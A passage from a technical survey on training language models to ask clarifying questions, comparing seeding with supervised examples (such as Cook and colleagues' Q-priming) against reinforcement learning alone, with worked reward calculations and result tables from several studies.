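The successful runs seem to have started with a high ask rate partly because the setup named the option of asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy measured something close to unprompted behaviour in their shopping test, since the prompt didn't mention that the model could ask or that it had to work out which product the customer meant. The model asked which product the customer meant in 0.6% of conversations. When Li and colleagues offered a model of the same family and size the choice of asking, it asked on 32.9% of ambiguous items. That rate is more than fifty times as high, but the tasks differ, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

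Khebour and Krishnaswamy can't show what unseeded training would have made of that 0.6%, because all their reinforcement learning runs started from SFT.

But naming the option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, three models had a tool for asking the user, and their ask rates ranged from zero to 52%. Seed-OSS had the same opportunity to ask in both of PPP's software tasks, but asked five times as many questions per session when finding functions as when writing the whole fix. A trainer therefore can't infer the starting rate from the prompt and has to measure it.

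How often a model asks questions before reinforcement learning also seems to matter more than whether it has seen examples. Li and colleagues' outcome-only run followed supervised training, but its ask rate started near zero and reached only 8.7% on ambiguous items. PPP used no examples and started at 50%, and its model learned to ask on every vague software request. The two runs also used different rewards and models, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

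A cleaner test would train the same model four times, with and without seeding, and with and without a hint in the prompt that it can ask. If the hint works only by raising the starting rate, a hinted run and a seeded run that start from the same useful-ask rate should improve at about the same speed. None of these studies made that comparison. They also don't include a run with no seeding, no hint and a measured starting ask rate near zero, where examples should matter most. Researchers may have tried such runs and not published the failures.

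Cook and colleagues come closer than most, because they trained the same models with and without injected questions.

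## Injecting questions before training: the Q-priming experiment

Cook and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, each with SFT on dialogues between a student and a teacher, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The only intended difference was that one version's SFT dialogues contained injected questions, and that version went on to ask questions much more often. This is the most direct evidence so far that injected examples matter, but it is weaker evidence about why, because the student in this task gets help from the teacher even if it never asks.

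### The student and the teacher

Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their method social meta-learning, a term from research on human learning. People learn facts from each other, and they also get better at learning from each other, for instance by working out when to ask for help and how to use a correction. The team wanted to train the second skill.

The student has four turns to solve an Olympiad-style problem from the Omni-MATH collection. A right answer ends the conversation. After any other message, the teacher replies with guidance. It can see a correct solution but has instructions not to reveal the answer.

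The teacher can be the same model as the student, since it needs only the private solution. Cook and colleagues also tried stronger teachers, which helped a lot when they taught an untrained student at test time but made much less difference when used during training.

A teacher that gave the answer away would make the student look better than it is. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same kind of dialogue, reports a search of the teachers' messages that found leaked solutions in about 0.3% of cases. That check used ordinary Gemini and GPT models, not trained to ask questions. A student that has learned to ask might push harder for the answer, and if the teacher gave it, asking would be rewarded more than it should be.

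A right answer on the first turn earns a reward of 1, and each further turn multiplies the reward by 0.7, so a right answer on the fourth turn earns 0.343. The reward is 0 if the model doesn't reach the right answer. Cook and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, for one pass over 2,000 problems in groups of eight. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested on 500 other problems, allowing ten turns instead of the four allowed in training.

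A model can evidently learn to make better use of replies through multi-turn reinforcement learning without Q-priming. On the maths part of the Lost-in-Conversation benchmark, which gives each problem in pieces, Gemma solved 62.7% before training, 63.7% after single-turn reinforcement learning and 69.9% after multi-turn reinforcement learning. On Omni-MATH, single-turn training with groups four times as large did about as well as multi-turn training on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation went on.

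Cook and colleagues measured how well untrained Gemma predicted the correct answer after each teacher message, and found no clear improvement as the messages accumulated. So even a good question probably wouldn't have helped the untrained model much. After SFT on successful conversations, the model's predictions did improve from turn to turn.

### Writing the questions in

Q-priming starts from dialogues in which the student makes mistakes. If the student's message on turn t is wrong, the procedure has a 0.75^t probability of replacing it with a question. A model that can see the correct solution writes the question, so the question can target the step the student needs. The idea came from work on seeding reasoning habits, described in "Choosing seed data".

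The probabilities fall as the conversation goes on, so most of the questions come early. The table counts the first turn as t = 1. (If the count started at 0, every wrong first attempt would become a question.)

| Turn | Chance of replacing a wrong attempt | Average questions, if every attempt so far was wrong | Chance of at least one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 1.31 | 89% |
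| 3 | 42% | 1.73 | 94% |
| 4 | 32% | 2.05 | 96% |

As an invented example, suppose a student has to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. In the original dialogue, the student adds the 333 multiples of 3 to the 199 multiples of 5, subtracts the 66 multiples of 15 once, and answers 466. The teacher points out that those 66 numbers are in both lists, so none of them should count. The student subtracts them again and gets the correct answer, 400.

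The edited dialogue leaves out the wrong answer, and the student opens with a question instead. It says it has 333 multiples of 3 and 199 multiples of 5, and asks how to treat numbers that are in both lists. The teacher gives the same hint, and the student answers 400.

The questions added to the student's turns seem to target exactly the mistake it is about to make. The original student did not detect that mistake, or it would have answered correctly. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate questions it might not be able to generate unaided, and on a new problem it may copy the form of a good question without asking about the right thing. Reinforcement learning can then separate the helpful questions from the others.

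Q-priming adds questions to a large share of the dialogues. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran similar dialogues on Omni-MATH with thirteen open models, each playing both student and teacher. On average, the students solved 23.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 52.1% within ten attempts, so about 54% of the solved dialogues contained at least one wrong attempt. If Q-priming edited a set of solved dialogues like these, at least 40% of them would then contain a question. A useful-ask rate of 10% is already enough to train directly, according to the rough guide in "Choosing between direct training, larger groups and seeding".

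### What happened to the two models

The model without injected questions is a fairer comparison than an untrained one because it also went through SFT on teaching dialogues, which show how the conversations work and how a student uses feedback. UserRL had no comparison of this kind.

During reinforcement learning, the unprimed model slowly began to ask questions more often. The primed model asked them from the beginning and kept asking. It also solved more of the Omni-MATH test problems over the course of a conversation. Cook and colleagues plot both results with 95% intervals but give no figures for either in the text.

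The gain in problems solved may not come entirely from asking. When Q-priming replaces a wrong attempt with a question, it also removes a mistake from the training data. If SFT trains on all of the student's messages, the primed model is trained on only a quarter as many wrong first answers as the unprimed model. The injected questions also carry information about the solutions, because their writer had access to the solutions. Either difference might make the primed model somewhat better at mathematics, regardless of what it learned about asking.

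The ask rate is harder to explain away, since imitating fewer mistakes wouldn't make a model ask questions.

On Lost-in-Conversation, the primed and trained model was more than five times as likely as the original Gemma to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts at an answer. Because the comparison is with the original Gemma rather than the unprimed model, it combines the effects of SFT, the injected questions and reinforcement learning. The ratio also doesn't show how often the model asked questions, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% would both be fivefold.

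The result is still interesting because the training problems were complete. A student's question about one of them asks for help with a step, as in the example about multiples of 15. On Lost-in-Conversation, the same model asked for facts that the user had left out. The habit of asking for help with a step seems to have carried over to asking for missing information. A trainer could use this when complete problems with known solutions are easier to find than realistic ambiguous requests.

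*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, training a model to ask probing questions that reveal hidden disagreements between collaborators. The untrained baseline had an F1 score of 28.0%, and reinforcement learning alone barely improved on it. SFT alone reached 38.1%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 51.8%. These results support seeding in general. Unlike Cook and colleagues' experiment, however, they can't isolate the effect of the example questions, because no version of the model had SFT without them.

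### What a question has to beat

The unprimed model may have been slow because it rarely sampled questions, but it may also have had little reason to ask them. In this task, the teacher gives feedback on a wrong attempt, just as it does in response to a question, and an attempt might also be correct.

Suppose a conversation has only two turns. The student's first attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and after feedback on a wrong attempt, the next one succeeds 40% of the time. With the discount of 0.7, attempting first is worth

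0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.424

If the student asks first, it can solve the problem only on the second turn, so asking is worth 0.7a, where a is its chance of success after the reply. Asking is better only if a is above 0.424 ÷ 0.7, or about 61%, which is roughly three times the student's 20% chance before asking.

The next table shows where this high threshold comes from.

| After a wrong attempt | Discount per turn | Value of attempting first | Success needed after a question |
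|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends | None | 0.2 | 20% |
| The conversation ends | 0.7 | 0.2 | 29% |
| The teacher gives feedback | None | 0.52 | 52% |
| The teacher gives feedback | 0.7 | 0.424 | 61% |

The model has little incentive to ask questions here, mainly because the teacher gives feedback without being asked, so the model can guess and still learn from the reply. In Li and colleagues' training, any answer ends the conversation, so a model that guesses gets only one attempt and can't use any feedback.

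More turns raise the threshold a little further. With four turns, as in the actual training, and a 40% chance of success on each attempt after feedback, a question must raise the success rate of the next attempt above 66%.

Suppose that the reply to a question is exactly as helpful as feedback on a wrong attempt. The student then solves the same 52% of problems within two turns whether it asks or attempts first. But asking is worth only 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364, against 0.424 for attempting, because the problems that the student could have solved at once now take an extra turn. If p is the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt and γ is the discount, the question must improve on an attempt with feedback by

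p × (1/γ − 1)

With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.7, that is about 9 percentage points. On a problem the student has no chance of solving alone, p is zero and a question only has to match the feedback. Asking should therefore be worthwhile mostly on hard problems, and it would be sensible for a student to learn to ask on those and attempt the rest.

The figure of 40% for the second attempt is probably generous for an untrained student. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the second attempt brought between 31% and 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, depending on the type of task. Applied to their Omni-MATH averages, this means that students solved somewhere between 32% and 40% of the problems within two attempts. A question would then have to lead to success on 43% to 50% of the problems. That is a lower threshold than 61%, but it is still about 10 points above what attempting achieves. (Their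 teachers couldn't see the solutions, and their students ranged from 1 to 120 billion parameters, so the numbers for Gemma-3-12B may differ.)

When Cupiał and colleagues told the students to revise their solutions but gave no feedback, the share of Omni-MATH problems solved rose by 20.7 points over ten attempts. With the best available teacher for each student, it rose by 36.9 points. More than half of the gain therefore came from the chance to try again rather than from the teacher's feedback, and a student that uses a turn to ask a question has one fewer attempt.

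The teacher may also be more helpful after an attempt than after a question, because a wrong attempt shows where the student's reasoning failed much more clearly than a vague question does. A precise question could make up for this, particularly if the student knows which step it is unsure of.

### Too rare or too weakly rewarded

Weak incentives slow learning in much the same way as rare sampling does. In the simple model under "How long the search takes", what counts is the starting ask rate multiplied by the average advantage of a rollout that asks:

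time ∝ 1 / (starting ask rate × average advantage of asking)

Suppose a question in the two-turn example leads to success 70% of the time. Asking is worth 0.49 and attempting 0.424. The standard deviation of the rewards for attempting is about 0.42, so in a large group a rollout that asks has an average advantage of about 0.16. If a question always led to success and immediate answers were right half the time, with no discount and no feedback, the average advantage would be 1. A model that starts by asking 1% of the time with an advantage of 0.16 will take about as long to learn as one that starts at 0.16% with an advantage of 1. The two models' ask rates would follow similar curves when plotted as multiples of their starting values.

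The slow rise in the unprimed model is therefore compatible with both causes. Some other features of the experiment narrow things down.

The ask rate rose, whereas training should have lowered it if asking had been clearly worse than attempting. The primed model also kept asking throughout reinforcement learning. Cook and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective would have preserved the habit if asking had earned much less reward. For the primed model, asking can't have been much worse than attempting, and may have been better.

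Reinforcement learning can also remove such habits. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematical and logical problems with a missing premise, and scored how constructively they responded. The models first had supervised training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems, with a reward only for right answers, then cut an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 22.8 to 8.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 29.2 to 5.3. Cook and colleagues also rewarded only right answers, but their student could ask a question to reach them.

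The persistence argument has a gap because Q-priming probably changed the quality of the questions as well as their number. Suppose the unprimed model usually asks for a general hint and then succeeds half the time, while the primed model asks about a specific step and succeeds 70% of the time. With a threshold of 61%, training should suppress the general requests and keep the specific questions. The unprimed model then has an incentive problem with its usual questions and an exploration problem with the good ones, which it rarely samples.

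Tong and colleagues' own method gives some reason to think that rarity alone can slow learning. When a premise was missing, asking for it earned the maximum reward of 1, regardless of the reply. Giving a formula with the unknown quantity as a variable earned 0.6, declining to answer earned 0.3, and making up the missing value without saying so lost 1 point. Although asking earned the most, declining became common early in training, while asking and giving formulas increased more gradually. Without the supervised start, the model learned all these responses more slowly and ended at a lower level on the same training budget.

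That pattern looks like an exploration problem, like the rare explanations in Abstain-R1. But Tong and colleagues' comparison removes the whole supervised stage, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from examples of asking questions.

By contrast, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes training in which weak incentives rightly discourage asking. Its method, DialogGRPO, compares candidate questions at the same point in a conversation by how much information they bring in. When all of them bring in little, the advantage works against asking, without an explicit threshold. The trained model asked questions on only 5.2% of requests that already contained everything it needed. In Cook and colleagues' task, many questions probably bring in little that an attempt wouldn't, because every problem is complete and feedback comes anyway.

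The evidence makes it unlikely that Cook and colleagues' experiment gave the model a strong incentive against asking questions. The results best fit a weak incentive to ask, combined with a low rate of good questions. Comparing rewards in the unprimed model's early rollouts, as described under "Rarely tried, or not worth trying", could separate the two.

### The missing runs

The experiment has two versions and one dose of questions. A few more runs would say much more about why Q-priming worked:

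| Run | Expected if asking is only too rare | Expected if asking pays too little |
|---|---|---|
| Train the unprimed model for longer | The slow rise turns steep | The ask rate levels off low or falls |
| Inject fewer questions | Asking spreads later but reaches a similar rate | Asking fades, whatever the dose |
| Inject useless questions | The model keeps asking and its questions improve | The model stops asking |

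The longer run is the easiest because it needs no new data. One pass over 2,000 problems is short. If the ask rate doubled during that pass, the simple model predicts that asking would become common after about as many steps again. Q-priming would then have saved some computing time without teaching the language model anything it couldn't have found unaided.

Testing smaller doses of injected questions would show how much seeding a trainer needs. Replacing 0.75 with 0.25 in the formula would turn 25% of wrong first attempts into questions, 6% of wrong second attempts and under 2% of wrong third attempts. Even that might be more than enough, so a useful test would include doses of 1% or less. If asking took proportionally longer to spread as the dose shrank, the unprimed model's delay would probably be due to how rarely it samples questions.

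A version with useless questions is the most informative of the three, and also the hardest to interpret. It would replace the same share of wrong attempts with questions such as "Should I continue?" The model would start with a high ask rate, but its questions would not help it. If it later found better questions, the main obstacle was getting it to ask at all. If it stopped asking, the content of the injected questions was probably essential. The run would also test the concern about removed mistakes, because if this model solved as many problems after SFT as the properly primed one, some of Q-priming's benefit must come from having fewer wrong answers to imitate.

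It is also unclear how far the result extends to other models. Cook and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on Qwen3-8B, but not the comparison with and without Q-priming. Klissarov and colleagues applied the multi-turn training to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash with no injected questions. Its score on a task about eliciting users' preferences rose from 29.3 to 32.5, while single-turn training lowered it to 27.4. In the game Twenty Questions, its score rose from 91.8 to 95.5. These gains are small, and both tasks call for questions by design, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would start asking questions in tasks that don't call for them.

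A larger model may not need Q-priming if it already asks questions more often, but *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* found that larger models did not consistently do so. On requests where the user's intention was vague, four open models asked 0.8% to 2.0% of the time, and three leading closed models asked 1.6% to 8.8% of the time. At the closed models' rates, between 12% and 52% of groups of eight responses would contain a question, so training without injected questions might work well for one of these models and very slowly for another.

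## Choosing seed data

In Q-priming, a model that can see the solution writes the questions. A trainer could instead take them from the policy itself or from a stronger model, and the choice affects what the policy learns to imitate. The trainer must also decide what should follow each question, how many examples to make, and when to stop training on them. Dialogue researchers were already using seed data in 2016, when Lipton and colleagues started a dialogue agent from a few successful episodes.

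### Who writes the questions

A model that rarely asks questions on its own can usually write some when prompted, and the trainer can keep the ones that help. *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared questions collected this way with questions from a stronger model.

Their students, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, worked on problems they usually failed and could put five questions to a teacher with 72 billion parameters. The researchers built the training data one turn at a time:

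1. Sample several candidate questions.
2. Put each one to the teacher and add the reply to a copy of the conversation.
3. Let the student try the problem several times in each copy.
4. Prefer the question that leads to the highest pass@k, reject the others, and continue from the preferred one.

The students then went through SFT on the preferred questions, followed by preference optimisation on the pairs. In one version the student wrote the candidate questions, and in the other a 30-billion-parameter model wrote them. The table gives pass@5 on maths problems.

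| Student | Who wrote the training questions | After one question | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No training | 51.2% | 80.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | The student | 70.6% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen | The stronger model | 78.0% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | No training | 48.9% | 74.9% | 90.5% |
| Mistral | The student | 69.4% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Mistral | The stronger model | 79.6% | 92.4% | 95.3% |

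Training mostly improved the first question or two. After one question, training on the students' own data produced about 70% of the gain from the stronger model's data, and after two questions the difference had almost disappeared. The stronger model's datasets were about a quarter larger, which may explain some of the difference. On coding problems, neither kind of data made a statistically significant difference for Qwen, while Mistral gained 5 points on average from its own questions and 7 from the stronger model's.

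So a trainer without a stronger model doesn't lose much. But the prompt told every student to ask, so the experiment tests the quality of questions rather than the ask rate. Examples meant to raise the ask rate should be saved without the instruction to ask, because otherwise the policy may learn to ask only when told to. *TRACE* (2026), which trains an agent to find causes in business data, similarly omits the hints from the saved prompts of its 1,200 seed examples, which come from a teacher model's successful runs.

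### What comes after the question

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to teach models to ask questions through self-training, found that the final answer in a seed conversation matters as well as the questions.

In STaR-GATE, GPT-4 saw a user's profile and wrote an ideal answer to an everyday request. Mistral-7B, which couldn't see the profile, then held ten short conversations about the request with another model playing the user. The researchers kept the conversation that most raised the original model's probability of writing the ideal answer, finetuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the new model's answers beat the original's on 72% of tasks.

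They also tried three endings for the seed conversations:

- **No answer.** The model became worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues had expected this, since a model trained only on questions may forget how to do anything else.
- **GPT-4's ideal answer.** The model started to hallucinate, probably because GPT-4 had used details from the profile that the conversation never brought out. Imitating such an answer means stating facts about the user that the model has no way of knowing.
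- **The model's own answer, given the conversation.** This gave the 72% result.

In all cases the user's replies stayed out of the loss.

### Questions inside the reasoning

Neither method does much to teach a model *when* to ask. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, tried to put that into the seeds by inserting questions where a model seems unsure of itself. They took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that thinks at length before answering, and split it into sentences. For each sentence they computed

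uncertainty = −(sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

A sentence scores 0.11 if its tokens typically had a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if they typically had a probability of 50%. GPT-4o-mini inserted a question and a made-up user reply at the most uncertain sentences. The result is a single trace in which the reasoning continues after each question and reply.

A model can be uncertain because the user left something out, because the arithmetic is hard, or because several wordings would do equally well. Only the first is a reason to ask the user. After SFT on these traces and reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model asked about 49% of ambiguous questions and 29% of clear ones on a separate test, a selectivity of 20 points. GPT-4o's selectivity was 11 points. This is a decent result, but it doesn't show that the placement of the seed questions was responsible.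 A run with the same questions at random points in the reasoning would test that.

### Examples in the model's own words

When the policy can't produce a good example unaided, expert-written examples are a poor substitute, at least in mathematics. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model on human solutions to Olympiad problems. The model performed much worse, both before and after reinforcement learning, than when it was finetuned on solutions it had written itself with help.

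Wu and colleagues showed the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution and told it to use them as a hint but solve the problem itself. They mixed the correct attempts with correct attempts made without a hint, and trained only on problems that the model originally solved less than a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 5.9% of all the problems only with hints and another 3.6% only without them.

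The next table compares the starting points after reinforcement learning. AIME and BeyondAIME are sets of competition problems.

| Starting point | Group size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 63.2% | 54.3% | 36.1% |
| Original model | 64 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| SFT on unaided solutions | 64 | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| SFT on unaided and hinted solutions | 64 | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

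Hinted seeds worked best, but they gained only 0.5 to 2.9 points over no seeding. Raising the group size from 16 to 64 without seeds gained 3.7 to 6.2 points. Wu and colleagues used fewer problems per step with the larger groups, so the number of rollouts per step stayed the same. The model could already solve most of the training problems, so exploration was less of an obstacle than it is for a model that almost never asks questions.

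The same method works for questions. The trainer shows the policy what the user means, has it write a question that would reveal this, and removes the hidden information before saving the example. However, a question written with the hidden information may be "Do you mean 2019?", and the user in the seed conversation will always agree. The policy then learns to suggest a single year, which will often be wrong when it doesn't have the hidden information. An open question such as "Which year do you mean?" avoids this problem because it works whatever the user replies.

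### Form and correctness

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which inspired Q-priming, provides the best-known evidence on how good seed examples have to be. The study used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two models of the same size began at a similarly low level. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in four habits:

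- **Verification:** checking a result, as in "Let's verify this".
- **Backtracking:** giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- **Setting subgoals:** breaking the problem into steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any training, and as it improved during training, it verified and backtracked more. To test whether these behaviors caused the improvement, the researchers finetuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen combinations of them. When they then repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen.

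Llama's score stayed at 30–35% with seeds that had empty reasoning and with seeds that had placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, so the benefit of real reasoning did not come from extra length. Empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

Most surprisingly, seeds that displayed the habits but reached only wrong answers worked as well as seeds with right answers. This makes sense if the seeds serve to get a behaviour into the rollouts. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, which can teach the model to backtrack well once it backtracks at all.

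This result is limited evidence about dialogue. Countdown is a puzzle with nobody to talk to, and backtracking, which means noticing that something has failed and trying something else, has much the same form everywhere. A clarifying question, by contrast, has to be about the right thing. "Could you provide more context?" has the form of a clarifying question but may bring in no useful information. The closest parallel in dialogue to Gandhi's wrong answers is therefore a conversation with a well-aimed question and a wrong final answer, not one with a badly aimed question.

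A wrong final answer may do more harm in dialogue. If the user has just supplied the year and the model gives the figure for a different year, the seed is an example of ignoring the user's reply. An arithmetic slip at the end is probably harmless, so the trainer can keep seeds for problems that the policy can't yet finish.

The seeds may not need to come from the target task either. Further pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected and rewritten to emphasize the four habits, also let Llama catch up with Qwen on Countdown.

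### How many examples, and how dense

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, work out how much one GRPO step on one problem improves a model's performance on others. For a small step it comes to

improvement ≈ η × √(α(1 − α)) × transfer

Here η is the learning rate and α is the share of the group's rollouts that succeed. The transfer term measures how much reinforcing this problem's successful answers and discouraging its failed ones also favours good answers to other problems. It compares the directions in which each answer would move the model's weights.

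The square root follows from the advantage formula. Each success has an advantage of √((1 − α)/α), and successes make up a share α of the group, so their combined push per rollout is α√((1 − α)/α), which equals √(α(1 − α)). The combined push from failures is equally large in the opposite direction. The factor is zero when every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, and peaks at 0.5 when half succeed. It rises steeply from zero, so one success in a group of 32 already gives 0.17, about a third of the maximum.

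Seeding can therefore help by creating some successes on problems that had none, or by making the successes more instructive. Cen and colleagues aimed for both, using artificial word problems with 15 to 20 calculation steps. They rewrote the example solutions to do one calculation at a time, and added two other behaviors, each with a probability of 10%. One was to gather the relevant facts first. The other was to try to calculate a quantity too early, notice that it can't be worked out yet, and go back.

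| Model and task | Seeds | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, word problems | Plain | 40.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, word problems | With injected behaviour | 44.8% | 91.4% |
| Llama 1B, word problems | Plain | 29.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 1B, word problems | With injected behaviour | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, abstract arithmetic | Plain | 13.6% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, abstract arithmetic | With injected behaviour | 2.2% | 55.2% |

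A model's performance after SFT can be a poor guide to choosing seeds. In the last pair of rows, the model with the injected behaviour started at 2.2%, far behind the model without it, but finished well ahead.

Changing the 10% to other values made little difference, as long as it wasn't zero. Cen and colleagues conclude that the exact density is not critical, because reinforcement learning adjusts it. That fits the simple model under "How long the search takes", in which a behaviour at 10% is already common enough to spread quickly. But the 10% seems to apply to each step, in which case about 80–90% of the solutions contained at least one premature attempt. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a much smaller dose, such as one question in a thousand seed conversations, would be enough.

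Seed sets for related tasks run from about a thousand examples to a few thousand:

| Work | Seed examples | What they had to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | About 1,000 | Tool format and conversation in several environments |
| *TRACE* | 1,200 | Answer format and tool use |
| Li and colleagues | About 1,300 | When to ask, answer or reason |
| Cen and colleagues | 2,000 to 5,000 | Answer format and reasoning habits |
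| Chen and colleagues | 4,000 | Questions in special tags within the reasoning |

Much of that effort goes into teaching the format. When Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples, only 15% of the model's questions had valid tags, compared with 64% with 2,000 examples and nearly all with 4,000. A chat model that asks questions in plain text has no tags to learn, so a few hundred examples may well be enough.

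The mix of seed examples matters as well as their number. SFT pushes a model towards the proportions in its examples, so if a fifth of the ambiguous requests in the seed data are answered with a question, the model's ask rate on similar requests should move towards 20%. The measured rate could still be zero under greedy decoding, as it was after CIGAsk's warm start.

Pairing every ambiguous request in the seed data with a clarifying question is not ideal, because GRPO can compare asking with answering only in a group that contains both. If the model asks 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight responses will contain both, and at 50% nearly all will. At 99%, only 8% will, so training provides very little signal about whether the questions were worth asking.

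### When imitation goes too far

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT taught the model to ask questions but made it worse at the task. Each test conversation started with a vague request. The researchers tested the trained models both with a simulated user who replied to questions and with the model writing the user's replies itself.

| Training | Who replies | Maths accuracy | Code pass rate | Document editing (BLEU) |
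|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 15.2% | 9.1% | 34.9 |
| SFT | The model itself | 15.3% | 9.9% | 28.3 |
| SFT | Simulated user | 9.7% | 9.1% | 24.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | The model itself | 20.8% | 10.9% | 41.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Simulated user | 32.7% | 22.9% | 41.4 |

BLEU measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference. After SFT alone, the model did worse at maths when it got information from a real source than when it made the information up. In one conversation that suggests why, the user wanted the largest value of x − y "given some equation", and the model asked which equation. The user supplied it, but the model went on reasoning as though it were still missing and invented one.

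The model had learned to imitate clarifying questions but not to use the replies. The loss may have contributed, because Chen and colleagues trained on the simulated user's replies as well as the model's own text, which teaches a model to continue past its question and write the reply itself. Reinforcement learning, where they left the replies out of the loss, fixed the problem in maths and code. In document editing, the user's replies ended up adding almost nothing, since the model that replied to itself did about as well.

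Chen and colleagues give no results for reinforcement learning without the supervised stage, so their experiment can't show whether the seeds were necessary.

SFT also copies unintended flaws from the examples. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search images, started from 7,267 example runs and discarded about a sixth of them. Some were too long, and others contained repeated long sentences or repeated announcements of a fresh start. After SFT, such habits led to endless loops in the rollouts. Versions of the model with a lower training loss often looped more, so the researchers chose their starting point using several measures from rollouts on 20 held-out prompts, such as how often the model gave an answer and how often it ran too long.

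Longer SFT can also narrow a model. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a small model to find items on a computer screen, then ran the same 1,000 steps of GRPO from two checkpoints of the SFT run. The version that started from 100 steps of SFT did better on every unfamiliar benchmark than the one that started from 900. That task is very different from conversation, but the result is consistent with common practice. According to *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), many recent systems use only light SFT before reinforcement learning. The same paper finds a benefit from variety among the seed solutions. For seed examples of asking questions, variety would mean different wordings, different missing facts, and some conversations where the question comes late.

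Reinforcement learning can remove seeded behaviours. When Gandhi and colleagues seeded all four habits at once, it strengthened backtracking and verification but largely removed backward chaining and subgoal setting. Each of those two persisted when the seeds paired it only with backtracking. A behaviour's survival seems to depend on the model's alternatives as well as on whether the behaviour helps. A policy seeded with both clarifying questions and answers that cover every possible meaning might keep only whichever is easier to produce.

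Seed examples can also show behaviour that depends on knowledge the policy lacks. The section "How question asking goes wrong during training" discusses this problem of imitating an oracle.

### Weighting conversations by reward

If the trainer already has many scored conversations, a separate seeding stage may be unnecessary. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, train on a fixed set of simulated conversations and give the better ones more weight. Nothing new gets sampled during training, which makes it about as simple as SFT. The objective to maximise is the average over the logged conversations of

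reward × (sum of the log-probabilities of the model's messages)

Maximizing the objective above also maximizes a lower bound on the real goal, which is the average reward that the new policy would earn, as long as no reward is negative. On the logged conversations, the goal equals the average of reward × u, where u is the new policy's probability of the conversation divided by the old policy's. Any positive u is at least 1 + ln u, so replacing u with 1 + ln u gives the lower bound. The objective is the only part of this bound that training can change.

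The bound is exact when the two policies agree and gets looser as they diverge. If a conversation becomes twice as likely, u is 2 and the bound is 1.69, but if it becomes a hundred times as likely, the bound is only 5.6. This is a problem for rare questions, where the trainer may want a hundredfold increase.

Mukherjee and colleagues call this version Refit. Another version, Swift, first standardises the rewards of conversations about the same task, much as GRPO does. Here are the weights for three invented conversations about the carryforward question. STaR-GATE would keep only the best of the three.

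| Conversation | Reward | STaR-GATE | Refit | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Asks a vague question, then gives both figures | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.22 |
| Guesses the wrong year | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |

Refit never trains the model against a conversation, while Swift trains it against those that score below average. A trainer can therefore approximate Refit through a finetuning service that accepts only unweighted examples, by repeating conversations according to their weights. For a conversation with a weight of 2.3, the trainer includes two copies, with a 30% chance of a third.

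Both versions, Refit and Swift, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations where it could ask a teacher questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 10% to 28% with Refit and 24% with Swift. On SciQA, it rose from 6% to 24% with Refit and 26% with Swift. A version of STaR-GATE reached 10% on OpenBookQA and 14% on SciQA. The standard errors are about 6 points, so the gains of Refit and Swift over the untrained model are probably real, but the differences between the two are too small to rank them.

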